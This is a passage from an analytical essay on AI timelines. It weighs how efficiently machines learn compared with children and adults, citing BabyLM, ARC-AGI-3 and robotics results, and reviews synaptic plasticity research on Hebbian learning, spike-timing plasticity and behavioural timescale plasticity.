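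An inherited starting point can make learning faster even though, as Patel rightly says, evolution did not hand down finished weights. Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They alternated evolutionary search with ordinary gradient training and did not let networks pass on their learned weights, so what a network learned could influence the next generation only through selection. They report that evolution still changed how later networks learned and made them learn faster. Selection may also store quite general solutions. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, distinguishes inherited solutions that fit only past challenges from ones that capture a problem's structure and work on new versions of it.

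Byrnes has a different objection, based on anatomy. If evolution were pretraining, he would expect a single pathway that starts in an inherited state and then changes with experience. But a fly's smell signals go both to a learning centre and to a separate region for inborn responses, and researchers have reported a similar split in *C. elegans*. This is good evidence that inborn and learned responses can use separate circuits, but not that the learning circuits start out random.

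Evolution therefore resembles a search for a good design more than it resembles the pretraining of a language model. This affects which of Cotra's anchors a forecaster should use. Her evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the compute needed to repeat the search blindly. A human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the compute needed to train one system once somebody knows the design. Engineers who can work out the design from theory, experiments or existing AI don't need most of the extra compute.

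### A later start and a steeper rise

Marblestone and Byrnes agree about the brain's two parts but disagree about what AI is missing. Marblestone emphasises the training signals, while Byrnes thinks the main thing missing is the cortex's learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks a capable AI would need only a few inborn drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths have unusual social instincts but can still master science and carry out elaborate plans. He guesses that a competent researcher might get these drives right after a couple of tries, or might find it extremely hard.

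If Marblestone is right, a discovery about the hypothalamus could improve existing networks and lead to transformative AI sooner. Byrnes's view implies that better rewards will not be enough and that progress will require a new learning algorithm.

Byrnes expects very fast progress after that, with the new method going from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in zero to two years. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that the method will need a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022. His example is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The total of 2 × 10²² FLOP is also 5,000 times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most recent Claude models.

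His explanation is that language models become useful early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system has to learn from scratch. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the research went into reaching the level of a skilled player, and going far beyond that took little more.

A commenter on the essay disputes this. They expect early versions of any new method to be inefficient and developers to combine them with language models and imitation. They think somebody with a large cluster would use a weaker version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. They also estimate that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play at Go took 30 to 300 times more compute.

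That multiple would slow developers only if the early versions already used most of their compute. If a method reached human level at 2 × 10²² FLOP, they could run it at 300 times that scale immediately. Byrnes's steep rise therefore depends on the first working version needing little compute, and he has no direct evidence that it would. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues instead that most plausible ways to make machines learn from less data require more compute than leading systems use now.

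Lack of compute is probably not holding up the discovery. Another comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, would cost roughly $200,000. Many laboratories could afford that if they knew what to run.

Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years is a guess about how long the search will take. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) offers a rule of thumb. If the last comparable breakthrough was *a* years ago, the chance that the next one is more than *t* years away is *a* / (*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something as important is nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. The chance of a wait of less than five years is 36%, and the chance of more than 25 years is 26%. Byrnes's range therefore looks too narrow at both ends, although the rule is crude and its result depends on which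 breakthrough counts as comparable.

AI may shorten the search for the algorithm. Anthropic's model found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem after people had failed for decades. A proof is easier to check than a theory of the cortex, so this is only modest evidence that AI would find the algorithm too.

Suppose a forecaster gives Byrnes's view a 20% chance of being right and expects that, if it is, the capability they are forecasting will almost certainly arrive after their current median date. They should scale their existing forecast down to 80% and spread the other 20% over later dates. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. For those later dates, they should also expect a shorter gap between the first impressive system and a far more capable one.

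### Rewards that developers already build

Language models are now trained on much more than predicting text. When a program can check the result, it can reward the model for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests. For other work, experts write scoring guides, and developers train reward models to predict people's judgements. A reward model is a little like a Thought Assessor, since it learns to predict a reaction and then does so for new cases.

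Patel reports that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the companies supplying their work earn billions of dollars a year. He takes this as a sign that models learn inefficiently. It also shows that developers can buy detailed objectives without knowing how the hypothalamus produces them. The gains can be substantial, as in Kaplan's example of the three Sonnet models.

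In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) argues that reinforcement learning (RL) adds little compared with imitation, partly because a reward carries little information. If a model writes 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and receives only a pass or fail, it gets at most one bit of information. When it imitates a text of the same length, it can learn from every token. If each token provided one bit, a figure made up for illustration, imitation would provide 10,000 bits.

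But some bits matter far more than others. Several commenters on the post pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery sells matters less than knowing when to try a different approach to a problem. Companies also use a large share of their training compute, perhaps 20%, for reinforcement learning, which they would be unlikely to do if it achieved little.

Research from 2025 is mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up or did better when given many attempts. *ProRL*, from Nvidia, reported that longer training produced solutions absent from the original model. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual setup simplifies the problem so much that it hardly needs reinforcement learning.

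Byrnes doubts Nvidia's interpretation and gives an example. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, even though every step was already within its abilities. This is a fair objection to calling the solution new, but it hardly matters to a forecaster, because the model can now often complete a task that was practically impossible for it before.

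### Observations that would separate the views

A controlled experiment could test Marblestone's hypothesis against Byrnes's. Researchers would train the same kind of network on recordings of what infants see and hear, with and without inborn-style signals such as a face detector, a mover detector and a curiosity reward that changes with age. If the signals cut the data needed a hundredfold, missing rewards would explain much of the gap between children and machines. If the signals had little effect but a new learning rule had a large one, the result would favour Byrnes's hypothesis.

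Byrnes's claim about language models is also testable. AlphaZero quickly surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go, and he has seen nothing comparable from reinforcement learning on language models. He argues that mathematicians can follow recent AI proofs quickly because the proofs mostly use existing concepts. A language model that used rewards to build a new field, with ideas that took experts years to learn, would be strong evidence against his claim.

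The most useful evidence for a timeline would be how language models perform on long projects in the real world. Byrnes doubts that they will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, forecasters would lose most of their reason to add years to their timelines for a missing brain algorithm. If models kept improving at checkable tasks but stopped improving at such projects, despite better rewards and more compute, forecasters should give more weight to his prediction of a later start and a steeper rise in capability.

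## How much less data people need than machines

Comparisons between children and language models usually start with word counts. In *Mapping the Early Language Environment*, Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) recorded the surroundings of American children under four and found an average of about 12,300 adult words a day. At that rate, a child hears 58 million words by age 13. A talkative family or a lot of reading could bring the total to about 100 million.

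Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open-weight model released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, which gives roughly 27 trillion words:

27 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 270,000

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 205,000 years to finish that much text. Other open models of the period were trained on around 15 trillion tokens, for a ratio of about 110,000.

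These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because they compare learners with different abilities. Qwen3 can program, and it handles more than a hundred languages, which no 13-year-old does. A proper comparison has to hold either performance or data equal.

### What a child gets besides words

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that children get far more data than language models if vision counts. His calculation gives the two optic nerves 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and a four-year-old 16,000 waking hours:

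2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

At LeCun's estimate of 2 bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 7 × 10¹³ bytes, about a sixteenth as much. But most of what the eyes send is redundant, because one moment looks much like the next.

Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk. Landau and Gleitman followed several of them in *Language and Experience* (1985). Their first words tended to come late, but at about three they spoke much like sighted children. One girl used "look" for exploring things with her hands and understood that other people could see from a distance. Vision therefore can't explain most of the gap in language learning. Touch, movement and conversation still might, because blind children have all three.

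Correction from adults probably explains little of the gap in grammar. Brown and Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' approval depended more on whether a child's sentence was true than on whether it was grammatical. Conversation could help in other ways, but *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue data nor rewards modelled on child development were enough to make a small model communicate well.

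In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a machine can learn from a child's experience. A boy wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a network on 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking life in that period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained it to give similar representations to a video frame and the words spoken at about the same time, and different representations to mismatched frames and words.

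The network then had to choose which of four pictures showed a named object. It was right 61.6% of the time on frames from the boy's own videos, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP scored 66.7% on the same test, but it was trained on 400 million captioned images, about 10,000 times as many captions as the network had.

The network did worse, scoring 34.7%, on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, which the boy had never seen. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to his surroundings. It also learned mainly to match nouns to pictures, and a two-year-old can do much more. The experiment shows that a general learning method can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, which counts against the view that learning them requires special inborn mechanisms.

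### Models trained on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, controls the amount of training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, one limited to fewer than 100 million words and the other to fewer than 10 million.

The best system in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge was GPT-BERT, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Hu, Mueller and colleagues report its scores in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). On the grammar test, a model sees two nearly identical sentences and has to prefer the grammatical one. On the world knowledge test, it has to prefer whichever of two statements is more plausible in a given situation. Guessing scores 50% on both.

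| | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| People | about 89% | about 95% |

Text with about as many words as a child encounters is nearly enough for a machine to learn the grammar this test covers. But it teaches the machine very little about how objects and people behave, which children learn largely by watching and doing. Adding images did not solve this in 2024, when no entry in the contest's image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines.

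The 2025 contest is the latest with a winner identified in the sources. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner of the 10-million-word track was a model that learns by filling in hidden words and adjusts which words it hides as training goes on. Other strong entries combined training objectives or borrowed from diffusion models. The 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

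The conditions differ from childhood in ways that mostly help the machine. Entrants can now train on the text up to ten times, with no limit on FLOP. The text is also richer than speech to children. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first contest's data was developmentally plausible and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

Hu and colleagues found that entries trained with more FLOP tended to do better, so a developer can buy some sample efficiency with compute. There seems to be a limit to this. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for a language model's error after one pass through D tokens with N parameters:

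error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term. With 100 million words, or about 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens, the last term is still 2.2 and the error is 3.9. The model is then as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely ones. With 1.4 trillion tokens the number falls to about 6. (This stretches the formula well below the amounts of data that Hoffmann's team used.)

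Machines can learn more from the same data through repeated passes and better methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the error could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. By combining repetition, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising), larger models and groups of models that pool their predictions, they matched a standard approach that had 5.2 times as much data. This gain is useful but small compared with a ratio of 10⁵.

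### A trained model against an adult

A newborn is a poor match for an untrained model because evolution has already shaped the newborn's brain. An adult is perhaps an even worse match, since adults who pick up a card game in ten minutes draw on decades of experience with rules, turns and winning. Adults are better compared with a trained model that has to learn something new from its input.

In 2024, Google tested Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model received a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, with no change to its weights. It translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials, but the person was better at translating from Kalamang into English.

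Games allow a finer comparison because researchers can count every action. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) describes an early system that trained on about 38 days of play for each Atari game. The professional tester used for comparison had practised for about two hours, so the system had roughly 450 times as much play.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and colleagues proposed that people learn games quickly because they build a theory of each one. Their system represented hypotheses about a game's objects and rules as a short program, explored to test them, and planned by running the program. It learned 90 simple games about as fast as people did, in minutes of play, while standard deep reinforcement learning took far longer and often failed. But the system started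 with a programming language designed for this type of game, so much of the knowledge it needed was built in.

In the same year, another group's system, EfficientZero, closed the gap on Atari without that help. It learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses those predictions to plan. With two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was 109% of the human tester's. Better algorithms had removed a 450-fold data disadvantage in six years, at least on those games.

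### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by François Chollet, measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The third version, launched in March 2026, is a set of small games with no instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions taken. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a baseline set by first-time human players (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

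*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that by September the model had scored 99.9% on the benchmark in a run where it kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), so the finer details are less certain than the two scores.

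Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December:

| Model | Standard software | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin's title seems too harsh in suggesting that little can be learned about the model from the higher scores. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so letting a model keep its own arguably makes the comparison fairer. OpenAI had already found in July that keeping earlier reasoning, and compressing it when it grew long, tripled GPT-5.6's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*), so much of what looked like slow learning was the model forgetting its earlier reasoning.

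The successful systems work much like the one Tsividis and colleagues built in 2021, except that nobody had to supply a language designed for the games. Zeng's team had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. By the team's own count, this approach reached about 99% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for rules and game states.

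An open model can do much of this on a single graphics card. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries short batches of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

A trained model can therefore play short, unfamiliar games in as few actions as people need. It uses a lot of computation to do this, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The games are also simpler than open-ended work, because every action has an immediate and repeatable effect, and developers can prepare a model on the public games and others like them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he says nobody knows how robust the ability is and expects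 many problems with open-ended work.

Learning from scratch remains much harder. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on little more than the roughly 1,000 puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test. It scored 44% on that version and 7% on the second. By late 2026 a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard, according to Faisal, while the contest's winner scored 91.25% on the private one. Pretraining probably explains much of the winner's lead.

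### How much practice a robot needs

Robots have no equivalent of the internet, so developers have to collect most of the physical experience that robots learn from. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. That is only 2.3 times the roughly 117,000 hours a 20-year-old has been awake, and the robot is much clumsier than the 20-year-old. Robots have not yet had the enormous advantage in experience over people that language models have.

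Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's latest robot model in November 2026. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long each took.

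The total training data for the skill is not public either. Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, built simulations from images of real scenes and generated thousands of varied practice runs, which the team combined with real demonstrations. A new worker would probably learn to sort brackets in about an hour.

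Results on other tasks were uneven. The success rate rose from 5% to 100% for serving pastries with tongs and from 0% to 70% for untying a ribbon, but reached only 40% for folding trousers.

Adapting a trained robot model takes much less data than training one from scratch. A smaller model that runs on the robot can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, as Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Two hundred examples is no longer absurdly more than a person needs. Developers still seem to want a lot more general experience. Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Texas in 2026 to collect it, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*.

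### Where experience is cheap

Needing more data than a person delays AI only if the data are hard to get. For text, the limit is some way off. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, 8.3 times Qwen3's training set. If the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's team found, that stock would support about 70 times as much training compute. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, developers would use it up in

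log 70 / log 3.6 ≈ 3.3 years

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on fresh text, which would extend this estimate to about five and a half years. Both figures are rough and are measured from Qwen3's release in 2025. Developers have also already begun to get much of their progress in other ways.

The main alternative to learning from human data is practice that a computer can score. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000. The program needed about 90 times as many, but this didn't matter because it could play them so quickly. Computers can also score mathematics with a proof checker and programming with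 tests, and progress has been fastest in those fields.

### Where experience is scarce

Many jobs offer no cheap practice. A maintenance engineer learns the quirks of one old plant, and a manager finds out whether a product was a good idea two years after launching it. Suppose a trained AI needed 100 times as much of this experience as a person does. The delay would depend on how many copies could learn at once and share what they learned:

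| Job | A person needs | The AI needs | Copies learning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parts in 1,000 similar factories | 500 hours | 50,000 hours | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Maintaining one unusual plant | 500 hours | 50,000 hours | 1 | 5.7 years |
| Choosing products that take two years to prove themselves | 5 launches | 500 launches | 50 | 20 years |

The inputs are invented, and the copies work around the clock. Needing a hundred times more data hardly matters in the first job but is a severe handicap in the third. Simulation would help with the second if somebody could build an accurate enough model of the plant, but building one also requires on-site data.

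The factor of 100 deserves the most doubt. The ratio of 270,000 for text would be the wrong number to use instead, because it describes learning a language and much of human knowledge from nothing. For a trained model, the ratio is about 1 or lower on ARC-AGI-3 and clearly higher on physical skills. Nobody has published a good measurement for a job that takes months to learn.

### Whether scale will cover the gap

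Vakde calls sample efficiency the most important problem in AI today. Patel also thinks models learn inefficiently, and a firm can't hire hundreds of experts to teach a model every job in every workplace. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

The case for scale goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same error with less data. The GPT-3 paper, published the same year, found that larger models also gain more from a few examples in their input. On this view, a model needs an enormous amount of data only once, for its initial training. It can then learn each later task from little data because the task resembles something it has seen.

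The two sides could both be right about what they measure. Hoffmann's formula suggests that scaling up a machine will not let it learn from only as many words as a child hears, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it doesn't need to. They disagree about whether learning from the input, helped by notes and files, will extend from games of a few hundred actions to jobs that take several months.

Results from 2026 somewhat favour scale. In March a forecaster could have cited a score of 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that machines lacked some human learning mechanism. Six months later that argument no longer held, because better models and better ways of keeping notes on what they had already worked out had been enough to raise scores. But notes work best for things a system can put into words, such as the rules of a game. They may help much less with a surgeon's touch or a negotiator's sense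 of when the other side is bluffing, which people seem to improve through changes in the brain itself.

How much this gap should delay a forecast therefore depends on the milestone. Software engineering has plentiful text to learn from and tests that are easy to run, so the gap is almost no reason to expect its automation later. If trained models will keep needing many times as much on-site experience as people do, forecasts of when machines will do nearly all physical and managerial work should be later, perhaps by several years. Anyone who expects automated research to come first should add less time, because finding a more efficient way to learn is one of the problems automated researchers would work on.

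## How synapses store and learn

A surgeon gets better with practice because neurons change, and neuroscientists think most of the change happens at synapses. They describe it with plasticity rules, which are formulas for how much a synapse's weight w changes when the two cells it connects are active. Some rules explain how a brain could record a single event. Others explain how it could solve the harder problem of finding which synapses to change to do better next time.

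### From coincidence to delayed reward

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. The simplest version of his rule is

Δw = ηxy

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is a small learning rate. If both activities are 1 and η is 0.01, the weight rises by 1 after 100 coincidences. An input that is often active while something else makes the cell fire will eventually be able to make the cell fire on its own, so the rule can store associations. But a stronger synapse also makes y larger, which strengthens the synapse further, so modellers have to add a limit. The change in weight also doesn't depend on whether the cell's firing helped the animal.

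In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires first and weakens if the receiving neuron fires first. Either way, the size of the change shrinks as e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the gap between the spikes and τ is typically about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds leaves 61% of the maximum effect, and a gap of 100 milliseconds leaves less than 1%.

Animals have to link events that are seconds apart, often after one experience, but synaptic plasticity based on spike timing normally needs many pairings of spikes. The review *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (Madar, Milstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard laboratory procedure for inducing this plasticity has no effect at the calcium levels found in real tissue unless the receiving neuron fires bursts instead of single spikes.

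Three-factor rules deal with the delay:

Δw = ηMe

Each coincidence of x and y raises a trace e at the synapse, which then fades. M is a later signal, such as a burst of dopamine, that acts on whatever remains of the trace. If the trace fades with a time constant of one second and M arrives two seconds after the coincidence, 14% of the trace remains. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) argues that such chemical signals are too slow and too widespread to give individual neurons the instructions that complex tasks require.

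### One event, one place field

The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, contains place cells. Each fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (Bittner, Milstein and colleagues, 2017) showed that a cell can acquire its place field in a single lap of a track.

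Researchers recorded the voltage inside single neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, while mice ran on a treadmill with their heads held still. They chose cells that showed no preference for any location. Occasionally, the dendrites of such a cell produced a plateau potential, a calcium-driven surge that lasts at least a twentieth of a second and makes the cell fire a burst. On later laps, the cell fired near the place where the plateau had occurred. This happened naturally in seven cells, after plateaus on an average of 1.4 laps. The researchers produced the same result in 20 more cells by injecting current on about five laps per cell.

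The synapses that strengthened had been active well before the plateau. On later laps, the cell's voltage began to rise an average of 3.8 seconds before the animal reached the place where the plateau had occurred, at points on the track where the cell had been silent during training. Hebb's rule predicts no change there, because the cell's activity, y, was zero.

If the rule covers a fixed length of time, a faster mouse should end up with a wider place field because it runs through more of the track in that time. The fields did widen, by about 25 centimetres for every extra 10 centimetres per second of running speed, which implies a window of seconds. With a window of milliseconds, running speed would have made almost no difference to their width.

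Experiments in slices of brain tissue allowed exact control of the gap between input and plateau. Five pairings with no gap tripled the strength of the synapses. The effect faded with a time constant of 1.31 seconds when the input came first and 0.69 seconds when the plateau came first. An input two seconds before the plateau therefore has 22% of the maximum effect, and one two seconds after it has about 6%. With the 20-millisecond time constant of spike-timing plasticity, an input two seconds away would have less than 10⁻⁴³ of the maximum effect.

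Bittner and colleagues called this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). It resembles a three-factor rule in which e depends only on x and the plateau serves as M. Because a plateau happens in one neuron at a time, M can differ from cell to cell. Plateaus in CA1 usually depend on input from the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main link with the rest of the cortex, so that input could determine which cells learn.

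The rule also weakens synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) showed that a plateau far from a cell's existing place field can create a new field and erase the old one. A single plateau does not always produce a lasting field. According to *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025), mice rebuild place cells daily by this mechanism. Cells that kept their fields over several days had about 5.4 likely plateaus per session, compared with 3.6 in cells that soon lost them.

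### What bridges the gap of several seconds

Calcium stays high in a synapse for tens of milliseconds, or a few hundred at most during a plateau potential, which is too brief to explain how a cell links events seconds apart. In *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024) looked for a longer-lasting trace in single spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Their training procedure strengthened the chosen spine by 90% and its neighbours by about 1%.

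The team could not detect activity during training in CaMKII, the obvious candidate for the trace because many kinds of synaptic strengthening require this enzyme. The activity appeared later, most often after 30 to 40 seconds, and along a whole stretch of dendrite instead of in the trained spine. Blocking the enzyme 15 to 30 seconds after training still inhibited the strengthening. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues had already found that mice with a mutation in the enzyme have a severe deficit in BTSP.

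CaMKII is therefore necessary, but something else must mark which spine was active, and nobody has identified it. Calcium released from stores inside the cell probably helps. An engineer can ignore the question, since a model represents the mark as a single number, e, whatever molecule carries it. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) simplifies the synapse further, giving it only two possible strengths. The model can still store a pattern after one exposure and recall the whole pattern from part of it.

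### Evidence from other parts of the brain

BTSP would matter more if the brain used it for other kinds of learning. Within CA1, it applies to more than places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026), researchers triggered plateau-like events in single neurons while mice did a memory task with smells, and the neurons then responded to new smells.

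Two preprints from November 2025 report plasticity driven by plateau potentials in the cortex. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* describes frequent plateaus in layer 5 of the mouse's primary visual cortex. A single plateau, whether natural or induced, quickly and lastingly changed how a cell responded to images. *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity* examines a higher visual area while mice learned about a new rewarded image. Plateaus changed the cells' activity, sometimes from one trial to the next, but fast trains of ordinary spikes did not. When the researchers inhibited the outer dendrites that start plateaus, the population adapted more slowly. This is the best causal evidence so far from the cortex, although slower change in neural activity does not necessarily mean that the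 mouse learned less well.

Other results suggest more caution about how widely behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) applies. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026), Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues recorded from CA3, the hippocampal region that supplies CA1, as mice ran through virtual corridors. They identified 68 candidate plateaus in 17 cells, but only a few were followed by a new place field. Plateaus in CA3 probably need some other condition before they change synapses. Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026), has found BTSP in some hippocampal cells but not all. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (September 2026) still listed as an open question whether BTSP operates beyond CA1.

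Brains may also have other ways to link events seconds apart. *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window to behavioral timescales* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary spike-timing dependent plasticity can span that gap when neurons fire irregularly. Results described in *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See* (Harvard Brain Science Initiative, 2026) suggest that the cortex may do some one-glimpse learning without help from memory structures such as the hippocampus. Researchers recorded single neurons in people looking at puzzling black-and-white pictures, and one look at the original photograph changed how neurons responded to the same picture.

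The largest gap in the evidence is behavioural. Madar and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether an animal needs BTSP to remember something that happened once, partly because experimenters cannot directly switch plateau potentials on and off. A place field is evidence that a cell has changed, but remembering an event involves much more than that.

### A fast store and a slow one

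The same review notes that BTSP saturates after a few events. This makes it suitable for recording a single episode, but not for learning what many episodes have in common, such as how people usually behave in restaurants. Small changes over many repetitions are better for that kind of learning.

A network that learns quickly also tends to overwrite earlier learning. Suppose a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. Training it only to output 0 for a new input, (1, 0), lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The output for (1, 1) then drops from 1 to 0.5. If training alternates between the two inputs instead, w₁ settles at 0 and w₂ at 1, and both outputs are correct. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this kind of forgetting in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference.

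McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids it with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records each episode quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little. If each memory uses a random 2% of the cells, any two memories share only about 2% of their cells, so storing a new one does little damage to the others. The hippocampus then replays the episodes during sleep and rest, and the cortex learns from them slowly, mixed with older material, as in the alternating training above.

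Patients who lose both hippocampi usually keep their older memories but cannot form new ones, which fits the theory. Replay also appears to matter, since rats learned a maze more slowly when Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay happens. *Short-term plasticity influences episodic memory recall* (2025) cites extensive evidence that the hippocampus becomes less involved in recalling a memory as connections within the cortex strengthen. However, the division of labour may be less strict than the theory suggests. If cortical cells change after a single plateau, as the two preprints report, part of the slow store can also learn quickly.

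### How current models keep new information

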